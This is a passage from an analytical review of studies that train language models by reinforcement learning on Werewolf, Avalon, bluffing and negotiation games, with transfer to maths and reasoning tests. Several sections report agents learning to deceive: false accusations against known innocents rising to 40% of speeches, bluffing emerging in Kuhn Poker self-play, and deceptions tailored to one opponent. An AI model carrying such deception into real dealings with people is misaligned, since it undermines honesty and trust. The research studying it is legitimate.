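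The side's win rate nevertheless rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1.0 in six-player Werewolf, from about 0.10 to at least 0.95 in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to between 0.65 and 0.75 in Avalon. Scores for identifying roles and influencing votes also improved. These results are far better than those in the earlier experiments, where one player learned from the outcome alone.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because the researchers also went from training one player to training a whole side, which gave the model much more control over the result. A fairer test would train the whole side twice, once with a reward for the game's result and once with the combined reward. They say they chose not to reward winning because it gave a sparse and unstable signal in preliminary runs. The reward for useful steps is also close to a reward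 for winning in Werewolf, since the village wins by executing the werewolves.

Another concern is that the players may have learned to recognise each other. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates won nearly every game once they had all learned to stay silent, so the researchers kept one teammate fixed to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues trained the whole side together, so a shared way of speaking could have helped the players identify outsiders. Near-perfect win rates don't prove that this happened, but ruling it out would require tests with unfamiliar teammates.

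Changing the opponents doesn't provide such a test. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained village played 100 games against each of nine models and won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B), so its success didn't depend on one particular opponent. But the village's members were still copies of the same model, and they made up most of the players whose votes it could influence.

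The preprint also reports blind ratings of complete nine-player games. Raters saw all the roles and the village's private notes, but not whether the village had been trained. They gave scores from 1 to 5, with 89 ratings for each version.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Understanding of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
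| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

In the 74 matched pairs of games, the trained version received the higher overall score 42 times and the lower one 7 times, with 25 ties. The gain in human-like play was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). Players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. The raters saw a clear improvement but still did not consider the play good, since every average was below 3 even after training.

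Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited human participants, but a language model may have supplied some of the scores. They repeat the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus to exclude an overlap between that opponent and what they call the "scalable evaluator", and human raters couldn't overlap with a language model. It is important to know who or what rated the matched games because they account for 148 of the 178 ratings. The raters could also see which side had won. They were told not to give a high score for that reason alone, but the result may still have affected how they judged the play.

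## Do the learned skills carry over to new games and new opponents?

An agent that wins at Werewolf after training may have learned to reason about liars, or only what works in Werewolf against the model it practised with. Researchers can separate these by testing the agent on a held-out game, against an unfamiliar opponent, or both. Zhang and colleagues tested their village against new opponents in the same game. The training study by He and colleagues changed both the game and the opponent. Their agents got better at new games, but the size of the improvement varied greatly between training runs. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the agents were still better at finding hidden players than before training, but no better at hiding.

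### Three games for training, three for testing

SocialGym contains 22 games in five families: six hidden-role games, simple games of strategic choice such as the prisoner's dilemma, economic games such as bargaining, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and two games about forming alliances. In the SocialGym tournament, He and colleagues had ten models play one another, and no model was best at everything. Gemma3-27B came last at the bluffing games, while a much smaller version with four billion parameters came third. If ability differs this much between families, training on one family may not help much with the others.

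The training study used only hidden-role games, three for training and three for testing.

| Game | Use | What the hidden side has to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Training | Two of six players are werewolves |
| Undercover | Training | Two of six players have a slightly different secret word from the rest, and everyone describes their word without naming it |
| Insider | Training | One of five players already knows the word that the group is trying to find with yes-or-no questions |
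| Spyfall | Held out | One of four players doesn't know the location that the others share |
| Resistance | Held out | Two of five players are spies who sabotage missions, as in Avalon but without Merlin |
| Chameleon | Held out | One of five players doesn't know the secret word that the others hint at with one-word clues |

The held-out games closely resemble the training games. All six involve discussion and voting, and a player trained on Undercover has already practised describing a secret word without giving it away. Resistance differs most, because nobody is eliminated and the players vote on teams.

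### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Qwen3-4B first imitated the turns of three stronger models in games they had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, controlling one seat. Its teammates were fixed copies of the model from the end of the imitation stage, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The reward depended only on which side won, apart from a penalty for replies the program couldn't read. Each update used 36 deals, each played eight times, so the model had played 51,840 games after 180 updates.

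For the test, He and colleagues used 720 fixed deals, 60 for each side of each game. The trained model now played every seat on its team, with Gemma-3-27B again as the opponent. The table shows win rates for three sizes of Qwen3.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, training games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| 4B, held-out games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
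| 1.7B, training games | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
| 1.7B, held-out games | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| 32B, training games | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| 32B, held-out games | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

For the 4B model, imitation added 23 percentage points on the training games and almost nothing on the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning added another 24 points on the training games and 15 on the held-out ones, so it seems to have taught the model something that imitation didn't. The 4B model won 54% of the held-out games, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Two equally strong models would each win half, so it had roughly caught up with an opponent almost seven times its size.

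Written advice helped less. GPT-5 studied records of the untrained model's play and wrote a strategy guide for each game. With these guides in its prompt, the untrained model won 42% of the training games and 43% of the held-out games, but the improvement on the held-out games could be due to chance.

The other two sizes gained much less on held-out games from reinforcement learning, 4 points for the 1.7B model and 7 for the 32B model. With 360 games per score, differences this small are hard to distinguish from luck. The 1.7B model gained more on held-out games from imitation, perhaps because it had more to learn about producing valid moves and coherent speech.

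### How reliable is the gain on new games?

The 54% comes from the best of several runs. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, the model again won 81% of the training games. Its held-out win rate reached 51% after 60 updates but fell to 38% after 180, slightly below its level after imitation.

The researchers also trained ten models with a lighter recipe, which used half as many deals per update and about a third fewer games in total. By the end of training, these models won an average of 75% of the training games and 46% of the held-out games. Their final held-out results ranged from 41% to 51%, and none reached 54% in any of the four rounds of testing. All ten finished above the imitation model's 39.7%, so some transfer probably occurred, but a typical gain is closer to 6 points than to 15. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because all ten comparisons use the same measurement of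 the imitation model, which has a margin of error of about 5 points.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they used held-out scores to choose which version of the main run to report. Another 60 updates raised the chosen version's win rate on the training games from 81% to 86% but cut its win rate on the held-out games from 54% to 45%. Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the result. If four versions were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the version on one set of new games and reporting its score on another.

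The model won 196 of its 360 held-out games (54%), and 110 of those wins came from the 120 games in which it played the Chameleon or the spies in Resistance. It won only 36% of the other 240 games.

Both of these roles reward a fairly simple habit. The trained spies played a fail card on 98% of their missions, compared with 64% after imitation. A Chameleon who is voted out can still win by naming the secret word, which the trained model did 92% of the time, compared with 78% after imitation. After the 60 extra updates, these rates fell to 60% and 37%, and wins in the two roles fell from 110 to 67. Wins in the other held-out games rose slightly, from 86 to 94, so the drop from 54% to 45% came from these two roles.

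In a further test, the trained models played 17 SocialGym games from all five families against nine other models. Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's overall Elo rating by 42 points, so it should win 56% of the time against a previously equal opponent. This put it level with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its rating in hidden-role games rose by 71 points, but that rating includes the three training games. Ratings in the bluffing games, alliance games and simple games of strategic choice did not change significantly at any model size. The 1.7B and 32B models also improved at bargaining, which is harder to explain, since the training games involve no trading.

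### One seat, a whole team or both sides

The researchers also compared three training setups, in which the model controlled one seat, every seat on its team, or both teams (self-play). After 40 to 60 updates, all three versions won about 68% of the time against Gemma-3-27B in the games they had trained on. The self-play version had never faced Gemma-3-27B in training, so early progress doesn't require training against a fixed opponent.

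The results of the three methods later diverged. Self-play won 43% of the held-out games after 40 updates but broke down near update 90, when the model began producing text until it hit the length limit. The same thing happened after a restart. Whole-team training won 80% of the training games after 180 updates, almost the same as single-seat training, but its held-out win rate stayed near 47%.

He and colleagues conclude that training a single seat gives the strongest and most stable gains. All twelve single-seat runs finished without breaking down, which is good evidence for stability. The evidence for better transfer is weak because they compare whole-team training with the best single-seat run. The ten lighter single-seat runs averaged 46% on held-out games, about the same as whole-team training, and the repeat of the main run did worse.

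### Finding hidden players and hiding from others

Next, the trained model played the same deals against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played. The table shows the 4B model's win rates by side, combined across all six games.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
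| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

After 180 training updates, the model had improved about equally against both opponents when it played on the majority side. When it played on the hidden side, its win rate rose by more than 22 points against Gemma-3-27B but did not rise against Qwen3.8-27B. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned deceptions suited to its training opponent.

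The seat assignments may explain part of this difference. The majority holds most of the seats in every game, so a model playing that side talks mainly to copies of itself, which behave in much the same way whoever the opponent is. A hidden player has to persuade a group made up mostly of copies of the opponent, so a new opponent changes nearly everyone it talks to. If the majority's teammates were also new, its skills might transfer less well than the table suggests.

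The Chameleon's results may be another example. The Chameleon can name the secret word only if the other players' clues and remarks reveal enough, and in the SocialGym tournament even stronger models often gave the word away during discussion. A model that learns to exploit one opponent's leaks will win less often against a more careful opponent. He and colleagues don't report whether Qwen3.8-27B leaks less, so this is only a possibility.

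The hardest test combines a new game with a new opponent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, the model's win rate on held-out games rose from 31.9% after imitation to 37.5% after reinforcement learning. The gain is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the version tested was chosen because it had good held-out results against Gemma-3-27B.

### What the trained agents do differently

Imitation mainly made the agents more careful. Untrained players who knew the secret word in Chameleon said it in 90% of their speeches, and imitation cut this to 28%. Incoherent speeches fell from 17% to 5%.

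Reinforcement learning then taught the majority side to vote together. The share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% to 82% in the training games and from 47% to 64% in the held-out games. In Werewolf, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37. Agents also called for votes against named players in 32% of their speeches, compared with 8% after imitation. This is probably the best evidence of a skill that carries over to new games, because it is measured directly from votes and voting in held-out games also improved in nine of the ten lighter runs.

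Seers became more open as well. The share of their speeches that announced an inspection rose from 35% to 63%, and all ten lighter runs showed a similar change. Openness helps in Werewolf, but in Chameleon it can reveal the secret word. Players who knew the word used it as their clue 20% of the time, up from 5%, and this mistake became more common in every lighter run. The agents may have carried a habit of openness into a game where it does harm. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Spyfall they named the secret location less often, in 8% of cases instead of 14%.

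The villagers coordinated partly by copying one another. In one game of Werewolf, the seer accused two players of pushing the village to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. All four then voted out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier remarks rose from 19% of speeches after imitation training to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 43% at 180 updates and 24% at 240. A judge model rated the agents less believable as copying rose, and its ratings recovered as copying declined.

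Repeating a teammate's accusation is an efficient way to agree on a vote if every villager does it, but people might find it ridiculous or suspicious. In all these tests, the same model controlled every player on a team, so the results don't show how the trained agents would perform with unfamiliar teammates.

Hidden players also copied their opponents, and at the peak 45% of their speeches closely repeated something an opponent had said, compared with 2% after imitation. As they trained, they made more false accusations and told fewer lies that the game's record could disprove. The share of their speeches that accused a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% at 180 updates and 40% at 240. Excluding Undercover, disprovable lies fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned these labels, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. The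 change makes strategic sense, because other players can check a claim about a past vote but can't easily refute a suspicion.

By 240 updates, parts of the agents' play had become mechanical. In the training games, 18% of speeches reused a sentence pattern from another deal, twice the rate after imitation. In the held-out games, 8.7% of actions were invalid, compared with 0.6% after imitation. In one deal, the other players caught the Chameleon and it was asked to name the secret word. It said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed its own clue, "moo". At 180 updates, the model had guessed correctly in the same deal.

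### Why did rewarding wins work here?

Zhang and colleagues found that the result of a game doesn't reliably teach a model social play, while He and colleagues conclude that it is enough. Training only one player can't by itself explain Zhang and colleagues' poor results, because He and colleagues' main run also trained one player. The scoring of losses doesn't explain the disagreement either. One study gave a loss a score of 0 and the other a negative score, but both subtract the group's average reward from each game's reward and divide by the standard deviation, so scores of 0 and 1 lead to the same update as scores of −1 and +1.

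Neither group has tested what caused the disagreement, but the following differences could have contributed:

- **Imitation.** He and colleagues' model had already learned from winning games. Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage, so their model may have spent much of its training on basic play.
- **Teammates.** The unchanging teammates in He and colleagues' games had also gone through imitation. They may have responded more sensibly to a good argument, which would make the reward more informative.
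- **The way of measuring success.** He and colleagues tested a team consisting entirely of trained players. Zhang and colleagues reported the reward during training, when only one player was learning. The same improvement in each player would change the result more in the first case.
- **The mix of games.** He and colleagues trained one model on three related games at once, which may have discouraged it from relying on tricks that work in only one. Zhang and colleagues trained on six games with a wider range of rules, apparently one at a time.

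A good first step would be to repeat He and colleagues' training without the imitation stage. Testing their finished model in one seat, with untrained teammates, would take even less work and would show how much of the apparent success comes from using the trained model for the whole team.

The two studies' results are also more alike than their conclusions. Werewolf is the only game both used for training, and Zhang and colleagues' model reached an average reward of 0.88 there before it declined. Feedback from winning was therefore enough to produce good play for a while, but the model didn't sustain it. The repeat run by He and colleagues also lost its early gains, though only on the held-out games.

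### Training on questions about beliefs

A model can practise one skill that games require instead of playing whole games. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on false-belief questions. The models improved on the kinds of question they practised but not on ones with different characteristics. Any improvement on unfamiliar tests came unpredictably during training and didn't extend to other unfamiliar tests.

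An earlier version of the study, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), reports results for seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each rewarded for correct answers on a different combination of three question sets. One set, FANToM, contains conversations that characters join and leave, so that some of them miss information. Training on its yes-or-no questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%. But when the model had to list every character who knew a fact in the same kind of conversation, the best of the seven copies scored 45.9%, compared with 43% for the untrained model.

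The trained versions scored between 57% and 62% on OpenToM, a set of stories that none of them had been trained on, and the untrained model scored 59%. Training could even lower scores. The version trained only on ExploreToM, a set of deliberately tricky stories, scored 14.5% on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, about half the untrained model's score.

Sarangi and Salam conclude that a model trained on first- to third-order questions from a set called HiToM had learned a pattern in the stories, which a program generates from templates, rather than how to follow beliefs. The model answered 94% of the fourth-order questions correctly, although it hadn't been trained on any. These ask what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. It got only 73% of the first-order questions right. Before training, it had scored 34% on the fourth-order questions and 66% on the first-order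 ones. A model that had learned to follow beliefs shouldn't find longer chains of them easier.

This affects how to read the more optimistic *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), which also trained a 7B model on questions up to the third order and treats the model's success on fourth-order questions from the same set as generalisation. It also reports better scores on two other story sets, but the fourth-order result alone is weak evidence of a general skill. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, models can reach up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental regularities. Questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable, because a model can often answer them just by keeping track of where things are.

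### Training on negotiation

Practice at one kind of negotiation helps with another mainly when both call for the same strategy. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B in each of six settings, then tested every copy in all six. Two settings involve haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace) and two involve dividing up items (Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo). The other two are a job interview about five terms of employment and a calendar task in which an agent arranges a meeting. Scores run from 0 to 1, and in the two price settings they measure how much of the possible gain the agent secures.

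A model trained on Craigslist did better than the untrained model as the buyer in Marketplace, without having practised there. Suppose the seller would accept $100, the buyer would pay up to $200, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The untrained model's score of 0.17 would then correspond to paying about $183, the Craigslist-trained model's 0.49 to about $151, and a Marketplace-trained model's 0.84 to about $116. Marketplace training also raised the score on Craigslist, from 0.32 to 0.50.

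A likely reason is that the same opening works in both. After training, 78% of buyers' first offers were below their target price, compared with 3% before. The Craigslist and Marketplace models had also imitated examples of bargaining before reinforcement learning, so the transfer may come partly from imitation.

Hua and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how similar the interactions are in structure. Results from the price settings support this well, but those from the two settings about dividing items don't. Training in one item-division setting raised the score in the other by only about 0.015, no more than the variation between repeated evaluations. Scores in both rose more after job-interview training. Overall similarity may therefore predict transfer less well than whether a particular strategy, such as a low opening offer, works in both the training setting and the new one.

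Learning a poorly matched strategy can make an agent perform worse. Calendar training lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-interview score from 0.48 to 0.31. Marketplace training lowered the job-interview score to 0.37.

Because of such effects, the order of training matters when one model learns all six settings. Hua and colleagues put the calendar first, so that later training could repair the damage, and placed the two price settings next to each other. The resulting model averaged 0.627. A model trained in an order designed to worsen interference averaged 0.562, and one trained in a random order scored in between. They appear to have trained each order only once, and He and colleagues' repeated runs differed widely, so a gap of this size may not be reliable.

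## Does playing such games improve general reasoning?

Researchers have trained small language models on games and then tested them on maths, science and coding questions. Most of the models improved, some by ten percentage points or more. These results are weak evidence that learning to bluff and to read an opponent improves reasoning, because models that practised only TicTacToe, where neither player can hide anything, made most of the same gains, and so did models whose extra training involved no games.

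### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the secret word, and its goal is to make the defender say the word without noticing. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say it. The defender wins by announcing that it knows the word and naming it correctly, but loses if it guesses wrongly. If nobody wins within a fixed number of turns, the game is a tie.

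Suppose the word is "umbrella". The attacker might ask, "What do you take with you when the forecast is bad?" A defender who answers "my umbrella" loses, but one who works out the reason for the question can announce the word and win. The attacker therefore has to hide the purpose of the questions, and the defender has to infer it.

The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B in two stages. The models first learned to imitate the winner's turns in games that GPT-4 had played against itself, with one game for each of 30,000 common words. They then played against copies of themselves for three rounds, and after each round, reinforcement learning made the winning side's turns more likely. To preserve the models' general abilities, the researchers mixed in examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with responses.

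The table shows average scores (geometric means) on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca alone | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The full training added about 3.4 points for LLaMA and 2.5 for Baichuan. But one round of self-play added at most half a point more than extra training on ordinary instructions did, so a large part of the gain didn't depend on playing the game.

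Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games in which the players aren't opponents, 20 Questions and Guess My City. It ended up slightly worse than the original model, scoring 47.8 after 20 Questions and 48.8 after Guess My City, and the researchers conclude that the contest between the players matters. The 20 Questions result only weakly supports this, because the score had dropped to 46.4 when the model imitated GPT-4's games, and self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, almost as much as the 1.5 points from the first round of Adversarial Taboo. The researchers attribute the Guess My City result to the game's narrow range of topics, which has nothing to do with deception.

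They also say it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the models that improved most on the tests were the ones that became better at deceiving.

### Kuhn Poker and how bluffing arises

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the imitation stage and trained models purely by self-play on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker is about the smallest game in which bluffing makes sense. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources, such as wood and gold, that they value differently.

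Kuhn Poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. A player can check or bet one more chip, and a player who faces a bet can fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

A player with the jack can't win by comparing cards, so she loses one chip if she doesn't bet. If she bets, an opponent with the king will call and she will lose two. But an opponent with the queen can't tell whether the bet comes from a king or a jack. If the opponent always folds the queen, the player with the jack wins one chip half the time and loses two the other half, an average loss of 0.5 chips instead of 1. Bluffing loses less on average than not betting as long as the opponent folds the queen more than two thirds of the time.

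Now suppose the bettor always bets with a king and bets with a fraction *f* of her jacks. When a player with the queen sees a bet, the probability that it is a bluff is

*q* = *f* / (1 + *f*)

Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so its average result is 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2. Folding always loses one chip. Calling is therefore better if *q* is above 1/4, which means that *f* is above 1/3. If a player bluffs with exactly a third of her jacks, an opponent holding a queen loses the same amount on average by calling or folding. A model needs no instruction to bluff, because self-play rewards it for betting with a jack whenever its copy folds too often.

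### Separate baselines for each role

In self-play, one model plays both sides, and one side may have an advantage. In TicTacToe, for example, the first player is more likely to win. If training rewarded every win equally, it would reinforce whatever the model wrote on the favored side, even when the model played badly and won because of that advantage.

To avoid this, Liu and colleagues use role-conditioned advantage estimation. For each game *G* and role *p*, the program keeps a running average *b* of past results and compares each new result *R* with it:

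*b*(*G*, *p*) ← α*b*(*G*, *p*) + (1 − α)*R*

*A* = *R* − *b*(*G*, *p*)

The constant α is 0.95, so each game changes the average only slightly. The value *A* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages everything the model wrote in that role.

Suppose a role wins 60% of its games, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its baseline settles near 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. In the opposing role, the baseline is −0.2, so a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. A win in the weaker role therefore has more influence than a win in the stronger one.

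Without separate baselines, training broke down. After about 200 updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

### What self-play did for test scores

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table shows average scores in per cent.

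| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base held across three runs with different random seeds. Self-play averaged 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each with a reported uncertainty of about half a point. Imitating twice as many games didn't help.

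But only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained to reason at length, gained 1.4. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the text reports a gain of about 2%, but the eight scores in its table average 74.3 before training and 75.3 after, a gain of 1.0 point.

Liu and colleagues think that games teach habits of reasoning that are also useful in maths. They had GPT-4.1 look for these habits in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, probably because few maths problems require it.

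These figures show that the trained model reasons in similar ways in both settings, but they don't show that it learned to do so from the games. Working through cases is a common way to solve maths problems, and any training that rewards careful answers could lead a model to do it more often.

### Using game-trained models in teams

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether game training helps models work with other agents. They trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason before answering, on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, so the two have to interpret each other's hints.

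Like Liu and colleagues, they compared results only within the same role. They also gave each turn credit only for points earned from that turn onwards. If *Rₖ* is the sum of those points, turn *k* gets the weight

*Aₖ* = *Rₖ* − mean(*R*)

where the mean covers all turns in the same role. In Hanabi, where each correctly played card earns a point, a clumsy hint late in the game therefore gets no credit for cards played before it.

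The researchers then put the trained models into two existing systems for answering questions. Agents in MAD argue for and against an answer, while agents in AutoGen solve the problem together. The table gives averages over seven sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Training | Alone | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| TicTacToe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
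| Kuhn Poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.0 |

Training on all three games added 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in cooperation. Yuan and colleagues say competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games for cooperation. The results only partly support this, because the model trained on Kuhn Poker, a purely competitive game, scored the same in AutoGen as the one trained on Hanabi.

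Some of the largest improvements involve few questions. The paper highlights a 10-point gain on AIME, a maths competition, but the test has 30 questions, so the model answered only three more correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained on all three games answered 15 more of the 198 questions correctly in debate but nine fewer when it worked alone.

For models working alone, one set of maths questions, AQUA, accounts for 85% of the improvement from training on all three games. The untrained model scored 39.8% on AQUA when working alone and 80.7% in debate, so the lower score probably had more to do with the form of its answers than with its maths. During training, the model also received rewards for valid moves and for short responses, and either could have raised its score by helping it give answers that the test accepts.

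To find out why debates improved, the researchers classified the failures on GPQA-Diamond. Failures in dealing with other agents, such as ignoring what they had said or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5%, while basic problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%. This supports the idea that the model learned something about interaction, but it doesn't show that the skill came from games with hidden information.

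### Trying to reward reasoning that transfers

A model can win at Kuhn Poker by memorising that a king beats a queen or by comparing the expected results of its options. A reward for winning reinforces both habits, but only the second is likely to help with maths. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that ordinary self-play can therefore teach habits that work only in the game. They also see a game's fixed rules and setting as an obstacle to carrying skills over to maths, where each step can create a new problem to solve.

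Their method therefore has GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning is abstract, clearly structured and based on general principles. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent over the game. Training replaces the usual weight *A* with

*A*′ = *A*φ + 0.2ψ

Suppose a win would normally count 0.8. If the model relied only on facts about particular cards and its reasoning didn't develop, φ and ψ are both 0 and the win counts 0. If both scores are 1, the win counts 1.0.

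Under the formula, a loss that would normally count −1.2 counts 0 if the reasoning was specific to the game, but −1.0 if the reasoning was perfect on both scales. After a loss, training therefore discourages the better reasoning but not the game-specific reasoning. Overall, training reinforces abstract reasoning only if that reasoning wins often enough or also earns a high ψ.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as Liu and colleagues. Its average score on the eight tests that both studies used rose from 33.1 to 43.3, and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, rose from 67.9% to 77.9%. People who rated 50 samples of each model's play found this model's reasoning more abstract and better developed than that of the untrained model or one trained with SPIRAL.

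The researchers also ran SPIRAL with its official code and got an average of only 37.5, compared with the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported. Rating the reasoning therefore added about 6 points over the rerun, but nothing over the originally reported score. The rerun scored lower on larger tests as well as on small competition tests, with 71% instead of 78% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and 54% instead of 58.5% on MMLU-Pro.

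The advantage over SPIRAL may also be overstated, because the researchers tried five values of the constant on the same tests and reported the best, 0.2. It averaged 43.3, while the others averaged between 38.9 and 41.7. SPIRAL scored 77.4% on HumanEval, so the improvement in coding hardly depended on the new rewards.

### Is hidden information responsible?

Training on a mixture of games can't show which game helped, so the table compares models that each trained on a single game. All of them started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores are averages over the eight tests.

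| Training game | Hidden information | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| TicTacToe | No | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Kuhn Poker | Opponent's card | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Simple Negotiation | What resources are worth to the other player | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| All three | In two of the three games | 44.5 | 43.3 |

In both studies, TicTacToe produced more than three quarters of the gain that Kuhn Poker did. Simple Negotiation, in which players talk and have private information, produced slightly less than TicTacToe. So most of the improvement doesn't require a game that allows deception.

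Models trained on Kuhn Poker scored higher than those trained on TicTacToe, by 2.1 points in one study and 1.3 in the other, but this advantage is too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion about whether bluffing helps. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on both games, it averaged 41.3, the same as with TicTacToe alone. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the TicTacToe model scored higher than the Kuhn Poker model when each worked alone (63.5 against 61.4) and slightly higher in debate.

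Even a reliable advantage might not come from practicing deception, because Kuhn Poker also gives a model practice in calculating with probabilities, which is why Liu and colleagues chose it. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a version of the game in which the opponent follows a known rule and never bluffs. The model would still have to compare uncertain outcomes, but it wouldn't have to consider whether its opponent was trying to mislead it.

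The results for coding are similar. In Feng and colleagues' study, the model trained only on TicTacToe scored 78.5% on HumanEval, compared with 77.3% for the model trained only on Kuhn Poker.

Training on TicTacToe even seemed to help with deception. Liu and colleagues tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game the models hadn't trained on, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of its games, the model trained on TicTacToe 79.9% and the one trained on Kuhn Poker 81.6%. TicTacToe can't have taught the model to lie or to detect lies, so most of this improvement must have come from something more basic.

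### What else could raise the scores

One likely explanation is that the model learned to follow instructions. When SPIRAL's training began, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although nobody can win TicTacToe in fewer than five. Many games probably ended because the model made an invalid move. By the end of training, the average was 9.5 moves. In a simple dice game that none of the models had practised, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games and the TicTacToe model won 97.6%. An instruction-following version of the model without any game training also won 97.6%.

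A base model could lose points in maths for similar reasons, such as stopping too early or giving its answer in the wrong form. Scores for Qwen3-4B-Base vary widely between studies. On MATH500, it scored 73.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 65.8% in Feng and colleagues', and 63.2% in *GameSmith*, a newer study of training on artificially generated games. A gain of five or ten points means less when the starting score depends this much on how researchers run the test.

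*GameSmith* (2026) tests one version of this explanation with a control. It trained models on the moves from successful games with all the reasoning removed, so that they could learn only the format of the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests fell from 45.5 to 28.8, and three other models lost even more, so the format alone does not improve scores. But the control also trained the models to answer without thinking, which is known to hurt them, as it did when SPIRAL broke down without separate baselines. Games could still help mainly by teaching a base model to reason at length and finish with a usable answer, habits it could also learn from many other tasks.

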